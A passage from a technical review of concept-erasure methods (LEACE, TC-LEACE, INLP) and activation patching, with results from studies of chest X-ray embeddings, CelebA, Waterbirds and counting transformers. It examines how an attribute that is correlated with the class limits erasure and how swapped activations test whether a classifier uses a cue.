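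The test that Kumar and colleagues used on text could partly fill this gap for images. A researcher studying gender and hair colour could train a hair-colour head only on photographs of women, check that its errors don't depend on gender, and then erase gender. If accuracy falls, the eraser has damaged either evidence of hair colour that correlates with gender or something else the head needs. The researcher doesn't need a label for the lost information to detect this damage.

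## Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the class

The remaining threat to the amnesic argument is a correlation between the attribute and the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by He and colleagues, is the fullest study of this problem in vision. It starts with a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share chest X-ray embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, but doesn't want to disclose which patients have a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so the two often appear together.

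### What the diagnosis already reveals

The study uses CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts outlined every pneumothorax and every chest tube. The reported totals imply these counts:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, β = 0.77, measures the association. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess whether there is a tube with an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2 = 0.886. He et al. call this imputation, and it requires no embedding.

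However, the diagnosis doesn't indicate which pneumothorax patients have a tube. If an embedding helps distinguish those with a tube from those without one, it contains information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't provide. The paper calls this conditional leakage. The natural measure is an AUROC computed only among images with the same diagnosis.

A score that carries no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis can't rank tube status with an AUROC above 0.886. A higher AUROC therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out, because a score can, within each diagnosis, separate images with a tube from images without one and still rank images with different diagnoses badly.

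### Why one kind of guardedness excludes the other

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns a class and an attribute that are associated, so that β is not zero. If a representation linearly guards the attribute, no linear score computed from it can have both of these properties:

- its average differs between the classes;
- within each class, its average is the same with and without the attribute.

The proof uses only averages. Suppose a score averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for images without it, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over images without one. In general, the average scores of these two groups differ by β times the difference between the class averages. Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have equal averages, so the class averages would have to be equal too.

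A linear score that still detects pneumothorax after LEACE must therefore respond to the tube within at least one class. If it separates the classes equally well with and without a tube, then within each class it must score images with a tube *lower*, by β times the difference in score between the classes, so the tube counts as evidence against pneumothorax. In the earlier bird example, β was 0.6 and the score remaining after LEACE was x1 − 0.6x2.

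The covariance of the representation x with the attribute z shows where the conflict comes from. It is the sum of two parts:

Cov(x, z) = average covariance within the classes + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of images with pneumothorax, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with a tube among images with and without pneumothorax, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of the two classes. The last term is nonzero only because the two averages differ and the tube is more common in one class. LEACE makes the sum zero. If the averages still differ afterwards, the last term is still nonzero, so the covariance within the classes must cancel it.

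Other erasers can't avoid this. SPLINCE keeps the covariance with the class, so it must leave some covariance with the tube within the classes. Even if erasure is complete and the representation is statistically independent of the attribute, any score that carries information about the class must depend on the attribute within at least one class. In fairness research, this is the conflict between giving two groups the same distribution of scores overall and giving them the same distribution among people with the same outcome.

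### The chest X-ray experiment

The main encoder in the experiment is RAD-DINO, which Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained on 838,000 medical images without text or labels. CANDID-PTX was not in its training data. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* reports tests on CANDID-PTX that suggest RAD-DINO represents tubes very clearly. A linear probe reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 90.8% for chest tubes and 80.1% for pneumothorax, although tubes are rarer.

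He and colleagues split the images by patient into five parts, fitted the erasers on some patients, trained new classifiers on the erased embeddings, and tested them on other patients. The table gives AUROCs. TC-LEACE is the paper's own eraser.

| What the score has to rank | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
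| Untreated pneumothorax against images with neither, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax against images with neither, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube status, using the linear pneumothorax score | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |
| Tube status within each diagnosis, using a trained attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

"Treated" means that a tube is visible. Before erasure, the linear probe detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones. After LEACE, it was much worse at detecting treated cases, as expected from Proposition 1.

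An AUROC averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative image, so the fall of 0.176 is the exact sum of the contributions from each kind of pair. By the counts above, 60% of pairs compare an untreated pneumothorax with an image that has neither pneumothorax nor tube, and another 39% compare a treated pneumothorax with such an image. The negative image has a tube in only about 1% of pairs. Pairs in which exactly one image has a tube account for 0.128 of the fall, or 73%.

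Most of that loss can't come from removing an advantage that the tube had given the probe on treated cases. The AUROC for treated cases fell by 0.335, but a drop of only 0.063 would have brought it to the original level for untreated cases. Another 0.078 matches the drop for untreated cases, and the remaining 0.194 is how far the AUROC for treated cases is now below that for untreated cases.

The MLP lost only 0.021, and its pneumothorax score after LEACE predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost exactly the value attainable from the diagnosis alone. LEACE had stopped linear classifiers from using the association between diagnosis and tube but had not removed it.

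LEACE also left much of the information about tube status it was meant to remove. An attacker trained on only the erased embeddings predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.804. The embeddings also reveal information beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor could miss because 0.804 is below 0.886. An attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached 0.771 among patients who shared it, where the diagnosis gives no help. Part of this leakage is linear. When the team fitted LEACE on the same embeddings it released, so that the group averages matched exactly, a logistic regression still reached 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it.

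Two other encoders gave similar results. The linear probe lost 0.169 with DINOv2 and 0.170 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions. The experiment still covers only one class and one attribute in one hospital's images, and the team had explored these data before fixing its hypotheses.

### Erasing within each class

TC-LEACE, short for task-conditional LEACE, gives up overall guardedness and equalises the group averages within each class instead. It works as follows:

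1. Among images without pneumothorax, compute the covariance c₀ of the representation with the tube label. Do the same among images with pneumothorax to get c₁.
2. Whiten the representations, as LEACE does.
3. Remove the part of each representation that lies in the plane spanned by the whitened c₀ and c₁, then undo the whitening.

The formula is the same as LEACE's, except that the projection Q covers up to two directions. Fitting the edit requires both labels for every image in the fitting data. The same edit then applies to every new image and needs no labels.

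With TC-LEACE, the linear pneumothorax probe scored 0.865, which is 0.042 lower than before erasure, compared with 0.176 lower after LEACE. Only part of this recovery comes from keeping the permitted association between tube and diagnosis. The probe also did better than after LEACE at distinguishing untreated cases from images with neither pneumothorax nor tube, where a tube can't help. Leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same, at 0.767.

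The estimate of c₀, a direction in 768 dimensions, is the weak point because only about 100 of the 170 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax were available for it. In new images without pneumothorax, a logistic regression predicted whether a tube was present slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

A seemingly gentler edit made the tube easier to detect. It subtracts from each embedding the part that a regression on the tube label predicts, which gives images with and without a tube the same average embedding, much like the oracle version of LEACE. An MLP's AUROC for the tube within each diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. Part of the overall difference between images with and without a tube comes from the difference between sick and healthy lungs. That part is absent among patients with the same diagnosis,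 so subtracting it creates a difference that a classifier with nonlinear layers could use to detect the tube.

### Predicting the loss before erasing anything

If the association forces the loss, it should be possible to calculate the loss in advance. He and colleagues derive a formula for scores that are normally distributed with the same spread in every combination of class and attribute. In its simplest form, the score separates the classes equally well with and without the attribute, with an AUROC of A in both groups. After perfect linear erasure, the AUROCs across groups become

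Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(A)) and Φ((1 + β) Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first value applies to pairs that follow the association, such as a treated pneumothorax against an image with neither, and the second to the reverse pairs. When β is positive, pairs of the first kind always outnumber the reverse ones, so the losses carry more weight than the gains.

For the X-rays, A = 0.886 and β = 0.77 give 0.61 for the first kind of pair and 0.98 for the second. The measured value for the first kind was 0.614. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because LEACE also lowered the AUROC within groups and its guarantee held only partly on new patients. The paper's fuller calculation lets the separation differ between groups. It predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons across groups, and the measured loss was 0.128.

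A broader test used the 85 CelebA pairs and four encoders from the earlier measurements. The association between class and attribute ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling as the class and high cheekbones as the attribute. Comparisons across groups lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. For MLPs, the average reduction was below 0.002.

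The formula's predictions, made before erasure, explained most of the variation in this loss across pairs, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96 depending on the encoder. A regression on the size of β alone had an R² of only 0.41 to 0.53. The formula does better because the loss also depends on how well the probe separates the classes and how many pairs span different groups.

On CelebA, the results did not support one hypothesis fixed in advance, that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear loss across groups, averaged over all 85 pairs. The average loss fell by about 0.007, but correction for twelve tests raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs. In the most weakly associated third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions where LEACE deletes one. Most CelebA pairs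 are only weakly associated, so the average is a poor guide to strongly associated cases like the chest tube.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the data in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used the regression edit described above to remove 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the embeddings of 230,697 X-rays, then retrained linear classifiers for ten findings. Sex was highly decodable, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was less decodable, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

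The strength of the association between attribute and finding, measured by the log odds ratio, explained 50.6% of the variation in these losses, and adding decodability explained only another 0.6%. The order of the attributes was also nearly the same for all six encoders, with rank correlations above 0.96, although one had learned only from everyday photographs and another from X-rays. If the losses reflected what each network had learned to rely on, one would expect the networks to differ more. But when the team fitted the relationship on nine findings and tested it on the tenth, it did worse than a constant guess for four findings, including pneumothorax. Kim and colleagues describe the losses as associations and make no causal claim.

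### Whether the original score used the tube

These results do not show that pneumothorax classifiers ignore chest tubes. Before erasure, the linear pneumothorax score predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.909, above the ceiling of 0.886, so it contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. He et al. consider this consistent with the tube acting as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease.

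Earlier studies had raised the same suspicion. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) found that a classifier did far worse on pneumothorax cases without a drain, which are the untreated and more dangerous ones. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-type models that classify X-rays from text prompts. Five of them scored better when all the pneumothorax patients had drains than when none did.

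*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample that is only weak evidence against a shortcut. Linear probes on the image encoder of MedCLIP, one of those six models, reached similar AUROCs on images with drains (0.840) and without (0.812). But each figure compares positive and negative images from the same drain group, so the presence of a drain can't help the probe in either comparison. The drain labels for healthy lungs also came from another network, and three of the five images that the team inspected were labelled as having no drain although a drain was visible.

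Better detection of treated cases doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut either, since treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. If doctors drain the larger collapses, the treated cases may be easier to see even without the tube. If drainage has already shrunk the collapses, they may be harder to see, and the gap in detection then understates how much the tube helps the classifier.

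Changing the images can separate these explanations. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier on CANDID-PTX. The classifier was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images, but on only 17.9% of images from which an image generator had removed the pneumothorax and left the tube, so it usually still reported the disease. A classifier trained on these data can therefore depend heavily on the tube, although this one was not the linear probe on RAD-DINO.

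The fall in that probe's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731 doesn't show whether its score depended on the tube. Proposition 1 implies a large fall even for a score that didn't depend on the tube, and the AUROC of a score that did would fall too. The probes were also retrained after erasure, so their AUROCs measure how well a new linear classifier can still separate the classes.

TC-LEACE could support a sharper test if researchers kept the original head. By the same algebra as for LEACE, it leaves a linear head's scores unchanged whenever those scores do not covary with the attribute within either class. In the bird example, it turns (x1, x2) into (x1, 0.3x1), and all three heads reach 84.1% accuracy, the same as after removing the clean background direction (0, 1). TC-LEACE therefore also distinguishes the heads that LEACE could not.

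He and colleagues did not try this on X-rays. On real images, the score could still change either because the head uses the tube or because it uses something correlated with the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube may also have a larger collapse or lie in a different position, and the edit would change the score of a head that responds to either of these, even if it does not use the tube.

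## Swapped activations and edited images as a check on erasure

A more direct way to separate a concept from its correlates is to compare two images that differ only in the concept, such as the same bird pasted onto a lake and onto a forest. In the two-number example, changing the background from land to water while keeping the bird and the noise the same raises x2 by 2. The score x1 doesn't change, 1.64x1 + 0.6x2 rises by 1.2, and x1 − 0.6x2 falls by 1.2. The comparison therefore distinguishes the three heads that LEACE could not, because the correlation between birds and backgrounds doesn't affect it.

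The change in score shows whether a classifier uses the background, but not where in the network. For that, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the network on both images and store the representations at every layer.
2. Run it on the first image again, but at one layer replace part of the representation with the same part from the second image.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the output moves towards the output for the second image.

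Many of these experiments use vision transformers, which represent each image patch as a vector called a token. These models also have an extra token, the CLS token, which the head normally uses to classify the image.

### Counting squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles, until it made no mistakes on test images. They then took an image with two objects, A and B, made a copy without B, and swapped tokens between the model's runs on the two images. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

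| Token | Layers | Effect of swapping it | Accuracy of the count probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B, or the blank patch in its place | early | changes the answer | low |
| Object A | middle | changes the answer | rising, but below 90% |
| Object A | final | none | above 90% |
| CLS | middle | none | above 90% |
| CLS | final | changes the answer | above 90% |

Object A is in the same place in both images, so its token can differ between the runs only because attention has brought in information about B. Swapping that token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A researcher who erased where probe accuracy was highest would have picked the final object tokens, which have no effect, and skipped the middle ones.

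Part of this result follows from the architecture. If the head takes only the CLS token, the object tokens can't affect the answer after the last layer. The layers just before the last are more informative. In one example with four objects, putting the rectangle's token into a run on an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but the answer stayed at 1 for layers 9 to 11.

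The claim that the middle tokens weakly encode the count is uncertain. The probes were trained on about 750 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each token, so more data might have revealed a stronger signal. The token may also carry something other than the count, such as whether another object is nearby. The four-object example fits this, since the swapped token raised the answer to 2 but never to 4. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, but they used one network and very simple pictures, and did not try erasure.

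In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used an edit closer to erasure on Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. They found the positions from which a probe could decode a property of a diagram, replaced the states there with an average state, and compared the effect with that of replacing the states at the same number of random positions. For the shape of a node, the targeted edit lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than the random one when made at the start of the language model and by 10.4 points more when made halfway through. Near the end, there was no difference. Probe accuracy at the image positions hardly changed over those layers.

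The test could not show whether the model used its information about the number of edges. In most layers, a probe could decode that number from every position, including blank background, so the targeted and random edits replaced the same states.

### How a background spreads through a classifier

Wang and Lu (2026) present the most detailed study of swapping in ordinary image classifiers in *Inference Dynamics*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and an extra object. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images.

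Because both datasets consist of pasted layers, the researchers could make matched copies without touching the bird or the car. They exchanged a water background for a land one, or the reverse, and in UrbanCars they also deleted the extra object. At each layer, they then replaced the states at the positions that the background or object had occupied in the picture with the states from the matched copy. They define *withdrawability* at a layer as

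W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score of the matched copy),

where each score is that of the class predicted for the original image. Suppose a bird on water gets a waterbird score of 6, and the same bird on land gets 2. If swapping the background positions at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, then W = 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the swap undoes most of the background's effect. If the same swap at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, then W = 0.1.

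The study included only pairs in which the matched copy lowered the score by at least 0.5, about half of those that passed the quality checks. Its results therefore describe images for which the background or object mattered to the score.

W falls with depth because the layers mix information between positions. A convolution combines neighbouring positions and attention can combine all of them, so after several layers the states at the bird's position also depend on the water. Replacing the states at the water's position doesn't remove the information about the water that has reached the bird's position. To track this mixing, Wang and Lu measured *locality*, the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the original positions. They call a cue locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three tested layers in a row.

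| Dataset | Network | Locality fell before lock-in | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (0 = first tested layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

For the transformer on Waterbirds, the median lies around the seventh of twelve blocks. Some loss of control is unavoidable in this model because the swaps never include the CLS token, and a head that takes only this token can't respond to changes made to other tokens after the last block. But that does not explain why control disappears so early.

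The exact lock-in depth depends on the method. It averaged 0.62 across both datasets and networks, but was 0.69 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.3. Swapping a larger region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. Choosing the replacement backgrounds differently gave similar depths for the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs. Replacing one water background with another, or swapping unrelated positions, did not reproduce the pattern.

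In amnesic probing, erasing the background at its original position in a late layer can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even though the classifier uses the background. Erasing a concept from the wrong tokens can have the same result. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on pairs such as a blue and a yellow banana. It found that swapping only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while swapping only the image tokens kept 70% to 101% of the effect of swapping everything. Erasing colour from the text tokens alone at that layer would probably have suggested that the models ignored colour.

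Concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer, addresses part of this problem. Another option is to erase it from the vector that enters the final head, as the CLIP experiments do, since everything that affects the predicted class must pass through that vector.

### LEACE and INLP on the same images

Wang and Lu also compared swapping with erasure directly. They fitted INLP and LEACE on data in which class and cue were balanced, so that a correlation between the two would not distort the erasure. They applied each eraser at one layer, chosen on validation data, and left the rest of the classifier unchanged. The "remaining gap" in the table is the distance between the edited prediction and the prediction for the matched copy, divided by the same distance without an edit. The results are averages over datasets, networks and cues.

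| Edit | Linear probe for the cue | Worst-group accuracy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 61.8% | 1.00 |
| INLP at the cue's positions | 51.8% | 81.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9% | 82.6% | 0.28 |
| LEACE at all positions | 50.4% | 82.1% | 0.27 |
| Swap at one fixed layer | 55.2% | 84.2% | 0.19 |
| Swap at a layer chosen for each image | 51.9% | 87.5% | 0.07 |

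Erasing and swapping both raise worst-group accuracy by at least 20 points, which indicates that these classifiers relied on the cues. Wang and Lu also conclude from the remaining gap that LEACE leaves some of a cue's influence in place even when a linear probe can no longer detect the cue.

The gap is a poor measure of how completely an eraser removes the background's influence, because an edit scores best when it reproduces the *opposite* background. Suppose a network gives a bird a 90% probability of being a waterbird on water and 10% on land. If an eraser removed the background's influence completely and left the probability at 50%, the remaining gap would be 0.28, the same as LEACE's average. LEACE's gap is therefore compatible with complete removal. This argument doesn't apply to the deleted objects in UrbanCars, because their matched copies lack the cue. LEACE also did about equally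 well at the cue's positions and at all positions, so information that had spread elsewhere in that layer is unlikely to explain much of its gap.

Worst-group accuracy favours swapping for a similar reason. A waterbird on land receives states from a picture of the same bird on water, which helps any classifier that counts water as evidence for a waterbird. The swap should also make a waterbird on water harder to classify. But accuracy on images whose cues match the class fell only from 98.2% without an edit to 97.1% after the best swap. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with a swap that almost reproduces the prediction for the opposite background, so I would put little weight on the smaller differences in this table.

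### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose two general measures for comparing edits. *Completeness* is how fully an edit produces the intended value of the concept, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties. They measure both with validation probes trained on separate, unedited data.

For an edit that should change a concept to another value, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. For an edit that should erase a concept with two values, the probe should be undecided. If it gives one value the probability p, completeness is

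1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

Selectivity is 1 minus the scaled change in a probe's prediction for some other property. The edit's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

All the tests used BERT, and none used images. The task was to choose the right form of a missing verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the control property was whether the nearer noun, "keys", is. The table gives the results at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

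| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | switch to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | switch to the other value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each representation across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The gradient-based methods, which change a representation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasers were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

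The erasers' low completeness does not prove that information survived. If a validation probe assigned "singular" a probability of 83.5% for every sentence, its output would contain no information about the subject, yet completeness would be 0.33, the same as INLP's. Canby and colleagues also suspect that the probe's outputs on erased representations may be arbitrary, because every English noun has a number and the probe was therefore never trained on a representation without one.

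They also found that more reliable edits changed BERT's answers more. But a model can still choose the correct verb half the time by chance after the subject's number is erased, while swapping in the wrong number should make it fail nearly every time. AlterRep reduced accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, a larger drop than even perfect erasure should cause.

The two measures would be easy to use on images, for instance with probes for glasses and hair colour. The ranking of methods may not hold for images, and it does not include LEACE. It also doesn't show that swapping is better than erasing, because AlterRep and the gradient methods compute their edits from probes, not from the activations of a second, matched input.

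### What swapping costs

Matched images are easy to make when a dataset consists of pasted layers, but ordinary photographs have to be edited. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits attributes, objects and relations in images, then uses the edited images for activation patching in vision-language models. For a collection of realistic generated pictures of dogs, Wang and Lu needed two segmentation models to outline each dog and a third model to fill in the backgrounds. They still rejected 7.2% of the automatically made pairs for faults such as a damaged dog or visible traces of editing. Canizales and colleagues, using an image generator, found that editing can also fail to remove the concept from the embeddings.

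Even a clean edit may change more than the concept. Replacing a lake with a forest changes the background from water to land, but it can also change the brightness and texture. Swapping in a second lake is a useful control because it changes those features but keeps the type of background.

Swapping also compares one value of a concept with another, whereas erasure is meant to test its absence. If a score falls when land replaces water, the water may have raised it, the land may have lowered it, or both. A matched image can lack glasses, but every photograph has some background, so the nearest substitute for no background is a plain one. On ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Wang and Lu's unedited ResNet-50 scored 72.8% when the background came from another image of the same class, 58.7% with a random background, and 60.1% with the natural background removed. Here,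 using a random background and removing the background lowered the score by similar amounts.

Grant and colleagues found that a partial swap, which combines states from two runs, often produces a state outside the network's natural distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews two further problems. Swapping only some directions within a state can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway, although researchers disagree about how often this happens. The measured effect also includes interactions between the swapped part and the rest of the network, which grow with the distance between the two states. Using matched images that differ as little as possible reduces these interactions. Running the whole network on the edited image avoids both problems, but it doesn't show which layer or token carries the concept.
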